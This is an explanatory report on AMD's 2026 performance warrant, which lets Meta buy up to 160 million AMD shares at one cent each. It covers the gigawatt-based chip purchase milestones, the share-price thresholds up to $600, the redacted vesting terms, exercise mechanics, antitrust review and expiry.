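# AMD's performance warrant for Meta: up to 160 million shares tied to chip orders and AMD's share price

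## The warrant and the chip agreement it came with

On 23 February 2026, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) issued Meta a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, alongside an agreement for up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's AI chips. The shares become available in batches as Meta buys chips and AMD's share price rises, and Meta must also meet conditions that the two companies have not published. AMD had given OpenAI a warrant for the same number of shares at the same price in October 2025, according to the quarterly report quoted in Filings Digest (2026).

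### What Meta agreed to buy

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built them for video games, but they also suit the arithmetic of AI models. Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, describes AMD as trying to keep pace with Nvidia, which took an early lead in adapting GPUs to AI. Instinct is AMD's line of GPUs for data centres.

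Meta was an Instinct customer well before 2026. It had installed large numbers of MI300 and MI350 series chips, and it uses Instinct GPUs to train models and to rank and recommend content (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). The new agreement is legally the eighth amendment to a purchase contract the two companies signed in May 2023.

AMD and Meta announced the deal on 24 February 2026, the day after signing it (AMD, 2026). Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over several chip generations. For the first gigawatt, AMD would supply a GPU based on its MI450 design and adapted to Meta's workloads, with shipments starting in the second half of 2026. The companies did not announce which chips would make up the other five gigawatts. Some may not exist yet, since in November 2025 AMD was planning to launch its next series, the MI500, in 2027.

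The GPUs arrive in Helios racks. Each rack is a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs, along with ordinary processors and networking gear, and works as one system. AMD and Meta developed it jointly through the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data-centre hardware.

The agreement covers up to six gigawatts of chips, but Meta committed to buy only the first gigawatt. On a call with investors that day, Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, said that AMD expected revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to the transcript from AMD (2026). At $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest figure that fits her description, six gigawatts would bring in $60 billion. Chapman puts the possible total above $100 billion. Both totals assume that Meta buys all six gigawatts, and Meta has other suppliers. Days earlier, it had announced a long-term partnership with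 Nvidia covering millions of chips, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the AMD deal as a way to "diversify our compute".

Deliveries are at an early stage. Dina reports that in late October 2026 Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them, and that AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future". AMD was shipping MI450 chips by early November, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

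### Why the order is in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts of electric power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is an odd unit for a chip order, and AMD does not explain the choice in its filing on the deal.

A data centre's power supply, which the operator secures years ahead along with the site, limits how many chips it can run. Meta describes its largest projects by their power use, and 孙 (2026), in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*, reports that the company is building four computing clusters of more than one gigawatt each. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said of the OpenAI order that AMD was planning several quarters out and "ensuring that the power is available", according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.

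The agreement is probably also measured in gigawatts because it spans several generations of GPUs. A GPU made in 2029 may do several times the work of one made in 2026 and draw a different amount of power, so a count of chips would mean little, while a count in gigawatts still makes sense when the product changes. Two new orders that AMD (2025) listed late in 2025 fit this explanation: OpenAI's was for 6 gigawatts, and Oracle's was for an initial 50,000 GPUs, all of them MI450s. But product changes can't be the only reason, because when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ordered MI450s in July 2026, the two companies counted the order as 2 gigawatts, as James (2026) reports in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Gigawatts seem to have become the customary unit for very large orders.

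AMD's filing does not define the "gigawatt equivalent" of GPUs that it uses for the warrant. The measure could include only the power that the GPUs draw, or also the rest of the rack, or the building's cooling as well. As an illustration, if each GPU counts for 2 kilowatts, one gigawatt is 500,000 GPUs, or about 7,000 Helios racks. If each counts for 1.5 kilowatts, Meta has to take about 667,000 GPUs, a third more. Nobody outside the two companies can say which figure is closer to the contract.

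### What a warrant is

A warrant gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares from the company that issued it at a fixed price until a fixed date. Using that right is called exercising the warrant, and the fixed price is called the exercise price.

Until it exercises, the holder is not a shareholder. Under section 11 of the contract, AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026), Meta has no vote at AMD's meetings and receives no dividends merely because it holds the warrant. (Section 3 softens the point about dividends. If AMD pays one, the number of shares under the warrant goes up to make good the loss.)

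A warrant is also similar to an exchange-traded call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. But the seller of a traded option is another investor, who delivers existing shares, while the seller of this warrant is AMD itself. AMD must keep enough shares in reserve and issue new ones when Meta exercises the warrant, which dilutes existing shareholders by reducing their percentage of the company. Without AMD's consent, Meta may transfer the warrant only to companies it controls, so the warrant has no market price and its value has to be estimated.

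The warrant is perhaps most similar to the stock grants that technology companies give their staff, and much of its vocabulary comes from them. Employees typically earn such shares by staying in the job, while Meta earns its shares largely by buying chips. In section 15, the two companies agreed to treat the warrant for tax purposes as a discount or rebate on the chips, not as pay for services.

### What the one-cent price does

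In most warrants, the exercise price ensures that the holder profits only from a rise in the share price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $200 and it issues a warrant with an exercise price of $200. If the shares rise to $250, the holder gains $50 on each. If they fall to $190, exercising would lose money, so the holder lets the warrant lapse.

An exercise price of one cent removes that protection. The holder gains $249.99 on each share in the first case and $189.99 in the second. Meta could buy all 160 million shares for $1.6 million, a trivial sum for either company. One cent is the par value of AMD's stock, a nominal minimum that a company assigns to its shares, and under section 3 the exercise price can never fall below par.

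Meta will therefore pay almost nothing for each share it becomes entitled to take, though by then it will have spent many billions of dollars on chips. The warrant's value depends almost entirely on how many shares Meta becomes entitled to take, which the conditions determine, and on AMD's share price at the time. Chapman's headline phrase, "option for 10% stake in AMD", is fair as a ceiling, but it could leave a reader thinking that Meta may take the stake whenever it likes.

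### Tranches, vesting and exercise

The conditions apply to batches of shares, called tranches, and each tranche has to pass through two stages. A small invented example shows how.

A maker of bakery ovens gives a bread company a warrant to buy 100 of its shares at one cent each. The first tranche, of 40 shares, vests once the bread company has bought 10 ovens and the oven maker's share price has reached $50. The second tranche, of 60 shares, vests at 30 ovens and $80. The bread company may not take the vested shares in either tranche until the ovens it bought for that tranche are baking bread.

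The bread company buys its first 10 ovens when the share price is $45, so nothing vests. When the price later reaches $52, the 40 shares vest, but the bread company cannot yet exercise the warrant for them because the ovens are still in their crates. Once the ovens are running, it pays 40 cents for the 40 shares, which are worth $2,080. Over the following years it buys and runs the other 20 ovens, but the share price does not reach $80 before the warrant expires, so the remaining 60 shares lapse.

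A share in the Meta warrant vests once a set amount of GPUs has been shipped or bought (the purchase milestone) and AMD's share price has reached a set level (the price threshold). It becomes exercisable only when Meta has also met what AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American companies file after a major event, calls "certain other technical and commercial conditions". Meta may therefore still be unable to exercise vested shares, even though "vested" usually means "yours" in everyday talk about stock grants.

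### The published terms and the redacted ones

AMD has published the outline of the arrangement in that filing:

| Term | What AMD has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Number of shares | Up to 160 million |
| Exercise price | $0.01 per share |
| Issue date | 23 February 2026 |
| Expiry | 23 February 2031, 5 p.m. Eastern time |
| First purchase milestone | Shipment of the first 1 gigawatt equivalent of certain Instinct GPUs |
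| Last purchase milestone | Purchase of 6 gigawatt equivalent |
| Top price threshold | $600 per share, for the final tranche |

The details are in six exhibits at the back of the contract, but AMD has redacted all of them in the public copy, leaving only bracketed asterisks under each heading. Some of the exhibits are minor, such as the form Meta fills in to exercise the warrant. Exhibit E, the vesting schedule, and Exhibit F, the exercise conditions, are more important.

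Without Exhibit E, the public does not know how many tranches there are, how large each one is, what the purchase milestones are between the first gigawatt and the sixth, or any of the price thresholds below $600. The exhibit also appears to list the GPUs that count towards the milestones, since section 15 refers to "the applicable products described in Exhibit E". Without Exhibit F, the public knows only that there are technical and commercial conditions and that Meta must meet them.

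AMD says it redacted the information because it is "not material" and because AMD treats it as private or confidential. The confidentiality claim is easy to accept, since a rival or another large customer would learn a good deal from the schedule. The claim that the information is not material is more debatable, because the schedule determines how many new shares AMD may have to issue at a given share price and volume of sales, and an AMD shareholder might well want to know that.

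The public part of the filing doesn't show how many shares are in each tranche. A natural guess is six equal tranches, one for each gigawatt, with about 26.7 million shares in each. But the filing is also consistent with a first tranche of 10 million shares or one of 60 million, and at a share price of $200 the difference between those two is worth $10 billion to Meta.

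## How chip purchases make the shares vest

### From the first gigawatt to the sixth

AMD has disclosed only the first and last purchase milestones. According to its notice of the deal, the first tranche vests when the first gigawatt equivalent of certain Instinct GPUs ships. All 160 million shares can vest only if Meta or companies acting for it buy six gigawatt equivalents in total.

The first milestone depends on shipment and the last on purchasing. Shipment is easy to date, because both companies can document the day the GPUs leave AMD. A purchase could happen when Meta signs a binding order, or only once it has received and paid for the chips. Suppose Meta orders its sixth gigawatt in December 2030 and AMD delivers it over the following year. If signing counts, Meta reaches the last milestone two months before the warrant expires, but if only delivered chips count, Meta misses it and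 the final tranche lapses. A factory delay at AMD would also hold up Meta's shares under a shipment test but not under an order test.

It is unclear from the public documents whether the later tranches depend on shipments or purchases. In its press release, AMD describes the milestones as a group as "associated with Instinct GPU shipments", which suggests that chips have to be delivered throughout. But AMD then makes the same split in the release between shipments for the first gigawatt and purchases for the rest, as did Jean Hu on the call with investors. A plausible reason for the split is that Meta committed to buying the first gigawatt on the day it received the warrant, so without a shipment requirement its lawyers could have argued that it had already met the first milestone. Meta has made no such commitment for the later gigawatts, so an order for them would be a new commitment.

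The GPUs Meta already owned probably don't count toward vesting. Lisa Su said on the call that Meta had installed "hundreds of megawatts" of MI300 and MI350 chips by February 2026 (AMD, 2026). But Hu said revenue from the new deal would begin only in the second half of the year, which implies that the count starts with the MI450 generation.

### The binding gigawatt and the optional five

An amendment to the 2023 purchase agreement requires Meta to buy the first gigawatt of chips, a commitment AMD calls "binding". AMD does not describe the other five gigawatts that way. Su said only that Meta "is expected to deploy" six in total.

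AMD did not attach the amendment to its notice, so it may contain obligations short of a firm order that the public can't see, such as deposits or cancellation fees. A firm order for all six gigawatts is unlikely, because AMD would have had good reason to announce one.

Meta committed to buying the first gigawatt of chips on the same day it received the warrant, so the first tranche looks like part of what AMD gave to get that commitment. Meta must take those chips even if the tranche turns out to be worthless. After the first gigawatt, Meta can stop buying, but the remaining tranches give it a reason to continue. If it stops, it keeps whatever it has earned from the first tranche and loses the rest when the warrant expires.

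Meta could lose more than the first tranche if it breaks the binding commitment. Under section 1 of the warrant, all unvested shares lapse at once if AMD terminates the purchase agreement early for cause.

ABI Research, a technology research firm, concludes that warrants of this kind leave customers with more power. That seems right for the optional five gigawatts, since AMD has already promised the shares and Meta decides whether to earn them. AMD has not disclosed whether it must supply those gigawatts if Meta asks for them, or at what price.

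The reward is also uneven because the shares vest in steps. If a milestone were set at three gigawatts, raising purchases from 2.9 to 3 gigawatts would meet the purchase condition for a whole tranche, but the next tenth of a gigawatt would earn Meta no shares by itself.

### When another company buys the chips

GPU purchases by Meta, its affiliates and "Authorized Purchasers" all count towards vesting. Authorized Purchasers are outside companies that buy "for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates", and their purchases can also go towards the binding first gigawatt.

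This matters because the company that uses an AI chip is often not the one that bought it. It may rent computing from a cloud provider that owns the GPUs, or pay over several years for equipment that a leasing company bought. If only Meta's own purchases counted, GPUs it used in either way would not help its shares vest. AMD and Meta seem to have had such arrangements in mind, since the warrant's tax clause refers to the "purchase or lease" of the products.

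The provision may also matter for more ordinary sales. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to begin shipping Helios systems in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). If one of them built racks for Meta, AMD's direct customer for the GPUs might be the server maker rather than Meta.

GPUs bought by an authorized cloud provider count toward vesting only if they are for Meta's "sole benefit". If a provider buys 10,000 GPUs and reserves all of them for Meta, they count, but they apparently don't if other customers share them, even if Meta is the heaviest user.

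The same limit makes it hard for one GPU to count towards both the Meta warrant and the OpenAI warrant. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked on the February call whether the two deals overlapped. Su said they did not, because the agreement with Meta "is really for Meta's workloads". AMD names no authorized purchaser in the public part of the filing, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the six gigawatts Meta plans to obtain through authorized purchasers.

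### How many chips make a gigawatt

The chip count depends on how much power the contract assigns to each GPU. A Helios rack holds 72 GPUs and 18 central processors, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026). The estimates below assume that the contract counts the power of the whole rack, and use four possible values for that power. The first column is the rack's power divided by 72.

| Assumed power per GPU, with its share of the rack | Power per rack | GPUs per gigawatt | Racks per gigawatt |
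|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kilowatts | 108 kilowatts | 667,000 | 9,300 |
| 2 kilowatts | 144 kilowatts | 500,000 | 6,900 |
| 2.5 kilowatts | 180 kilowatts | 400,000 | 5,600 |
| 3 kilowatts | 216 kilowatts | 333,000 | 4,600 |

Counting only the GPUs' own power would raise the number of chips Meta has to buy, and counting cooling as well would lower it.

Prices don't narrow the range much. A Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026), so a gigawatt of racks would cost $23 billion to $51 billion. All of those figures fit Hu's description of "significant double digit billions".

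The calculations below assume 2 kilowatts per GPU, or roughly 7,000 racks per gigawatt. The 2-kilowatt figure is a convenient middle value rather than a measured one, and it applies only to the current generation.

### The pace needed to reach six gigawatts

Su described the deal as "6 gigawatts over five years", which matches the life of the warrant. An even pace from February 2026 to February 2031 would be 1.2 gigawatts a year. But AMD began shipping the new GPUs in volume only in the third quarter of 2026. Counting from 1 October 2026, Meta has about 4.4 years to buy all 6 gigawatts, so it needs nearly 1.4 gigawatts a year. That is about 9,500 Helios racks a year, or 26 a day.

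Meta took roughly two years to install its earlier "hundreds of megawatts" of Instinct GPUs, which came to less than one gigawatt. It would have to install AMD chips at least about three times as fast and keep up that pace until 2031.

The later Meta receives its first gigawatt, the faster it would need to receive the other five before the February 2031 deadline. If the first arrives by the end of June 2027, the other five would have to follow at about 1.4 gigawatts a year. That rate rises to 1.6 if the first takes until the end of 2027, and to 2.3 if it takes until the end of 2028. The real deadline may be somewhat earlier than February 2031, because Meta needs time to meet the exercise conditions after the last tranche vests. The contract allows up to 180 extra days for regulators to approve an exercise, but unvested shares cannot vest in that time.

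AMD's plans for 2027 could include a substantial delivery to Meta, though perhaps not 1.4 gigawatts. Kovar reports that on AMD's results call in November 2026, an analyst put the planned deployments of AMD chips in 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts across all customers, and Su replied that AMD knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. Meta would need nearly half of that total to keep to the average pace.

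Other customers also have large claims on it. Anthropic's first gigawatt, which would take a third of it, is due in the first half of 2027, according to James. OpenAI, whose order is as large as Meta's, expected to start bringing Helios systems online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to add them faster throughout 2027, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). Microsoft and Oracle are Helios customers as well. If Meta gets one gigawatt in 2027, it will need about 1.6 gigawatts in each of the following years, as described above.

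That is demanding, but AMD could probably supply it if its output keeps growing. AMD expects total revenue to rise by more than 80% in 2027, with data-centre AI chips among its fastest-growing products, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026). Su said on the same earnings call that AMD was already adapting its next series, the MI500, for deployments of several gigawatts at leading AI developers.

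Supply is still a constraint. Su said that AMD had secured wafers, packaging and memory for its expansion (Wheatley, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, 2026), but AMD's managers acknowledged that demand exceeds supply, according to 东方财富网's summary of the call.

Whether Meta will want the chips is harder to judge. It is building the sites for them, but it is also a large Nvidia customer, and only the first gigawatt is certain to come from AMD.

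### Deliveries so far

AMD has kept to the starting date it gave in February 2026, when the MI450 was still in testing. The Helios systems were in full production by late July, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD then began shipping the MI455X, the standard GPU in the MI450 series, in volume in the third quarter.

In late October, AMD said Meta was testing its first Helios systems. On the November call a week later, Su named Meta among five customers that had brought their first racks online, and said customers were running "their latest models and workloads" on them. Because she was describing the five as a group, the October statement is better evidence of Meta's own progress, which it puts at an early stage. AMD has not disclosed the number of racks or megawatts at Meta.

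It is also unclear whether those first racks contain the custom GPU that AMD promised for the first gigawatt. In October, according to Dina, AMD still said that Meta "will deploy" that chip. The racks may hold standard MI455Xs instead. AMD's phrase "certain AMD Instinct GPU products" is broad enough to cover both, but the list of products that count is in the redacted schedule.

AMD forecast total fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, up from $13.4 billion in the third quarter. Su expected Helios deployments to rise substantially as the server makers joined in. AMD gave no separate forecast for Meta.

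There is no sign that AMD has completed the first gigawatt or that any tranche has vested. Neither Dina's report of the October announcement nor Kovar's account of the November call mentions either event. AMD did record a large charge for customer warrants in the third quarter, but 东方财富网 describes it as a non-cash adjustment to the warrants' fair value, or estimated worth. AMD can make such an adjustment before any shares vest.

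AMD's data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter. AMD expects AI chips to overtake server processors within that business only in the fourth quarter, so AI chips must have brought in less than half of that, or under $4.3 billion. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest price that fits Hu's description, that would pay for less than 0.43 gigawatts across all customers, including older GPUs. If AMD books revenue at about the time it ships, Meta cannot have received its first gigawatt by the end of September.

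Meta is also very unlikely to receive a full gigawatt of chips by the end of December. The top of AMD's forecast for fourth-quarter revenue is $17.5 billion, about $4.1 billion more than in the third quarter. Even if AI chips accounted for the whole increase, they would bring in around $12.7 billion over the two quarters, enough for about 1.3 gigawatts at the same low price. Meta would have to receive nearly four-fifths of those chips while four other large customers were installing racks of their own. At $20 billion per gigawatt, all of AMD's customers together would receive less than one gigawatt. The first purchase milestone is therefore unlikely to be reached before 2027, and the first tranche will vest then only if AMD's share price has also reached the required threshold.

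## How AMD's share price limits vesting

Each tranche has a price threshold as well as a purchase milestone, and the thresholds rise with each tranche, up to $600. AMD's shares traded at roughly $197 just before the announcement, so the final tranche required the price to triple, a rise of about 25% a year over the warrant's five-year life. The lower thresholds are unpublished. The first could be $200, which would have been almost no obstacle in February 2026, or it could be $400.

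### Four combinations of orders and price

AMD's notice of the deal ties vesting to Meta's purchases and makes it "further subject to" the price thresholds, so a tranche must meet both conditions to vest. Jean Hu also listed both conditions together on the February call, according to MarketBeat. For the final tranche, AMD has published the conditions as purchases of six gigawatts and a share price of $600.

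| Meta's total purchases | AMD's share price | Final tranche | Earlier tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 gigawatts | Reaches $600 | Vests | All vest |
| 6 gigawatts | Peaks at $450 | Does not vest | Vest if their threshold is $450 or less |
| 3 gigawatts | Reaches $600 | Does not vest | Vest if their milestone is 3 gigawatts or less |
| 3 gigawatts | Peaks at $450 | Does not vest | Vest if they meet both of those limits |

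The table assumes that a threshold stays met once the shares have reached it, which AMD has not confirmed. All 160 million shares vest in the first case, because the final tranche has both the largest purchase milestone and the highest threshold. Nothing vests at any share price until AMD has shipped the first gigawatt.

If Meta has bought all six gigawatts of chips but AMD's share price has not risen above $450, buying more chips will not vest the remaining shares. Meta can only wait for the price to rise, and as far as the public terms show, it can do so until the warrant expires in February 2031. If the share price has reached $600 but Meta has bought only three gigawatts, it can largely fix the shortfall itself by ordering more.

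### AMD's shares pass $600

AMD's shares first closed above $600 on 21 September 2026, seven months after the announcement. They rose 9.95% that day to $615.52, according to *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time* (Smith, 2026). *AMD Joins $1 Trillion Club As Chipmakers Rally on AI-driven Demand* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, confirms the date and gives a price of $613.31 during trading.

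The shares kept rising for another two weeks. They reached an all-time high of about $658.52 on 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026). By 2 November they had fallen 29% from that peak, closing at $466.84 according to AMD's price history, cited in EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The table also includes a June record from Asianet Newsable's *AMD Tops $900B Market Cap For First Time* (2026) and a December price from EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026).

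| Date in 2026 | AMD share price | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | About $197 | Price before the announcement |
| 15 June | $558.37 | High during the day, a record at the time |
| 21 September | $615.52 | Close, the first above $600 |
| 6 October | About $658.52 | All-time high |
| 30 October | $504.80 | Close |
| 2 November | $466.84 | Close |
| 12 November | $594 | High for the month |
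| November | $370.40 | Low for the month |
| 27 November | $418.68 | Price late in a shortened session |
| 4 December | $448.31 | Price in mid-morning |

The day after the October peak, Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* raised the question of whether Meta had earned the full warrant. Meta had not, because the $600 threshold applies to the final tranche, which also requires Meta to buy six gigawatts, and Meta had almost certainly not received even one. Citing Reuters, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reported that deliveries under the Meta and OpenAI deals were only getting under way in early November.

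For a few weeks, AMD's share price was high enough for every tranche on at least some days, but Meta's purchases were too small for any of them to vest.

### How the companies measure the price

The September crossing may still have had a lasting effect. That depends on how the redacted vesting schedule measures the price, and when.

A threshold could require either a single closing price, in which case AMD met the $600 test on 21 September, or an average over several days. The shares had closed at about $559.82 on the previous trading day, near the end of what Smith describes as a five-day rally of about 25%. Even if they had closed at that price on all four preceding trading days, the five-day average on 21 September would have been about $571, below $600.

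AMD's shares had fallen back to about $566 by the close on 29 October, so any run of closes above $600 lasted at most 28 trading days. If the schedule requires 30 consecutive closes above the threshold, AMD has not yet met the $600 condition.

The contract defines two average share prices, but neither definition mentions vesting. The first is a five-day volume-weighted average, which gives more weight to prices at which more shares changed hands. AMD and Meta use it to calculate how many shares Meta gives up if it pays the exercise price in shares instead of cash, and how much AMD pays for any leftover fraction of a share. The second, used for dividend adjustments, is the average closing price over ten trading days. Because the companies avoided relying on one day's price in both cases, an average would be unsurprising in the vesting schedule too.

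It matters even more whether a threshold stays met after the price falls. Suppose Meta buys its sixth gigawatt in June 2030, when AMD's shares are at $450. If the 2026 peak still counts toward the $600 threshold, the final tranche vests at once. If the price must be at $600 on the day Meta reaches the purchase milestone, Meta loses the tranche. The schedule could also let the tranche vest later if the price reaches $600 before the warrant expires about eight months after the purchase.

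If one close is enough and counts permanently, AMD's share price no longer limits vesting, and Meta would only need to buy the chips and meet the exercise conditions. If earlier peaks don't count, the shares would have to rise about 34% from their 4 December price to reach $600 again. AMD's notice refers to the "achievement" of price thresholds, which sounds slightly more like a one-time event than a level the shares must hold. However, a single word in a summary is weak evidence for a term that could decide what happens to the final tranche.

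It is also unclear how a stock split would affect the thresholds. Companies often split each share into several cheaper ones after a large rise in their share price. In a four-for-one split, Meta's 160 million shares would become 640 million, and a $600 share would trade at about $150. Section 3 of the contract adjusts the number of shares and the exercise price, but it does not mention the thresholds. If the last threshold stayed at $600, AMD's shares would have to reach the equivalent of $2,400 at pre-split prices.

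Meta's lawyers are unlikely to have accepted that, so the redacted schedule probably includes an adjustment. If it doesn't, Meta could invoke section 7, in which AMD promises not to use any "voluntary action" to avoid the warrant's terms. Section 13 also allows the two companies to amend or waive any term in writing, so they could agree on an adjustment or lower a threshold.

### Why add a price condition

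The purchase milestones measure only how much Meta buys, not whether the sales are good for AMD. If AMD sold Meta six gigawatts of chips at a loss, Meta would still reach every purchase milestone. But AMD's share price would probably fall, which would make the later share-price thresholds harder to reach.

The price thresholds also give existing shareholders some protection. Because Meta would pay only one cent per share, it would want the shares even after their price collapsed, and without the thresholds AMD could then have to issue all 160 million. With them, AMD issues the final tranche only if its share price has at some point reached three times its February 2026 level. However, if a threshold stays met after the price falls, AMD could still have to issue shares during a later slump.

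On the February call, Hu said that AMD had issued the warrant "to strategically align the interests of both companies", according to AMD's transcript. The purchase milestones give Meta a reason to buy chips, and the price thresholds also give it a reason to want AMD to do well with other customers. Meta can help somewhat, for example by improving software that other Instinct customers can use or by showing them that Helios works at a large scale.

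ABI Research similarly argues that Meta and OpenAI will get the large gain only if AMD keeps winning market share from Nvidia. That reasonably describes what AMD wants from the arrangement, but AMD's share price can rise without those gains in market share, either along with Nvidia's or because AMD sells more of its other products.

### What else moves AMD's share price

After the deal, AMD's shares hit a record on 6 May 2026, during a general boom in chip shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks large chip companies, was already up more than 59% for the year, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). It had risen more than 38% in April alone, its best month since at least October 2000. AMD's market value crossed $1 trillion in September, also during a wider rally, according to Ruberry (2026) in *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*.

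AMD also makes central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers and servers. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's market cap hits all-time high, Intel hits 25-year high* attributed AMD's record value in the spring to demand for CPUs from agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Joins NVIDIA In Elite $1 Trillion Club*, credited growth in servers and AI hardware for the September milestone. Large share-price moves can also coincide with the launch of small products. AMD's shares rose more than 8% in early trading on 15 June as it began selling a $3,999 computer for AI developers, according to Asianet Newsable.

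Meta also buys AMD's CPUs. Under the February agreement, it will be a lead customer for the next generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, according to AMD's press release. Those processors do not count towards the purchase milestones, but strong sales of them could help the share price reach the thresholds.

Instinct orders probably contributed to the rise too. Investors pay for profits they expect, and by September AMD had announced the orders from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It is very difficult to say how much of the increase from $197 to $615 came from those orders. The increase did not depend on Meta already using the chips, because the shares passed $600 about a month before AMD said that Meta was testing its first Helios systems.

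A fall in the wider market can also limit how much of Meta's warrant vests. On the morning of 4 December, AMD's shares fell nearly 9%, but Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron each fell nearly 8%, so most of the drop seems to have had little to do with AMD itself. If a similar fall came just as Meta reached a purchase milestone, and the schedule tested the price only on that date, Meta could lose a tranche because of a general sell-off in chip shares.

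AMD and Meta could have reduced this problem by measuring AMD's shares against an index of chip companies, as some companies do when they set executives' share awards. The final threshold would then have risen from $600 to $1,200 if the index had doubled since February 2026, or fallen to $300 if it had halved. AMD's notice gives the final threshold as $600 per share, with no mention of an index.

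## From vested shares to shares Meta can sell

After a tranche vests, Meta must still meet the conditions for exercising the warrant, exercise it, and possibly wait for antitrust clearance before it has shares to sell. None of the warrant shares had vested by 27 June 2026, according to AMD's quarterly report for that period.

### The technical and commercial conditions

The redacted exercise conditions apply to each vested tranche, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Jean Hu told investors on a February call that Meta had to achieve "key" technical and commercial milestones, but gave no examples. Lisa Su did not discuss the milestones, and none of the ten analysts who asked questions raised them, according to AMD's transcript.

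That is all AMD's officers have disclosed, so outsiders can't tell how hard the conditions are to meet. The public part of the contract sets no deadline for meeting them other than the warrant's expiry. AMD and Meta can waive the conditions by written agreement.

### Exercising the warrant

Once shares are exercisable, Meta can take all of them at once, take some and leave the rest, or wait. To exercise, it hands the warrant to AMD with a completed form and chooses how to pay. It can pay one cent per share in cash, or it can use a "cashless exercise", in which it gives up a few of the shares instead. AMD and Meta agreed on this formula for the second method:

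X = Y(A − B) / A

- X is the number of shares Meta receives.
- Y is the number of shares for which it is exercising the warrant.
- A is the market value of one AMD share, measured as the five-day volume-weighted average up to the day before exercise.
- B is the exercise price, $0.01.

If Meta exercises the warrant for 10 million shares when A is $500, it receives 10,000,000 × (500 − 0.01) / 500 = 9,999,800 shares. The 200 shares it gives up are worth $100,000, the amount it would have paid in cash.

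The formula matters much more for an ordinary warrant. With an exercise price of $200, the holder would receive 6 million shares under the same calculation and give up the other 4 million. At Meta's exercise price of one cent, the cost is trivial either way, but the choice of method may affect how soon Meta can sell, because of a securities rule explained below.

### Antitrust review

AMD must deliver the shares within five business days of the exercise, unless regulators have to approve it first. The main law is the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, which requires companies to notify the US government of large acquisitions and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. The act covers purchases of voting shares as well as whole companies.

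The basic filing threshold was a little over $130 million in 2026. At AMD's early December price of about $448, Meta would pass it with roughly 300,000 shares. Even a small tranche of 10 million shares would be worth about $4.5 billion.

The law exempts investors who hold no more than 10% of a company purely as a passive investment. Meta's full stake would probably be below 10%, but it is designing a custom GPU with AMD, so its lawyers may hesitate to call it a passive investor. Under the contract, AMD and Meta decide whether a filing is necessary after taking legal advice.

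If they decide that it is, they must file within 20 business days. They can file before Meta exercises the warrant, so the waiting period need not delay delivery of the shares. One review might also be enough for every tranche, because an investor that has cleared the highest dollar threshold can generally keep buying for five years without a new filing, as long as it stays below 25% of the company.

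The two companies must make a serious effort to win regulatory approval, but neither has to sell a business or accept limits on how it operates. Regulators could therefore block Meta from exercising the warrant even after it has met every condition in it. That seems unlikely for a minority stake without special voting rights.

If regulatory approval is still pending when the warrant expires on 23 February 2031, the deadline moves 180 days later, to 22 August. This applies only if Meta has already committed irrevocably to the exercise and met every other condition. AMD's warrant for OpenAI has no such extension. It also gives AMD sole control of the antitrust strategy, whereas AMD and Meta share control under the newer contract.

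### Expiry and early termination

When the warrant expires, the contract treats Meta as having exercised it for all exercisable shares, even if Meta takes no action, and AMD cancels the rest. The same happens if AMD ends the purchase agreement early for cause.

| Status of a share at that point | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Not vested | AMD cancels the right to it |
| Vested, but exercise conditions not met | AMD cancels the right to it |
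| Exercisable, but not yet exercised | Meta receives it, subject to any regulatory approval |
| Already issued to Meta | Meta keeps it |

The outcome in the second row could be expensive for Meta. Suppose Meta has bought enough chips to vest 20 million shares and AMD's share price has passed the threshold, but one technical condition is still unmet at the deadline. Meta would lose the whole tranche, worth $10 billion at $500 a share. Meta would therefore have a strong reason to meet the conditions early, and AMD would have some bargaining power if Meta needed a waiver in the final weeks.

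Even if AMD ends the agreement early because Meta has broken it, Meta still receives the shares that were exercisable by then. The public text does not define "cause" or cover cases where Meta ends the agreement because AMD has failed to deliver. Those terms may be in the purchase agreement, which AMD has not published.

### Meta's rights as a shareholder

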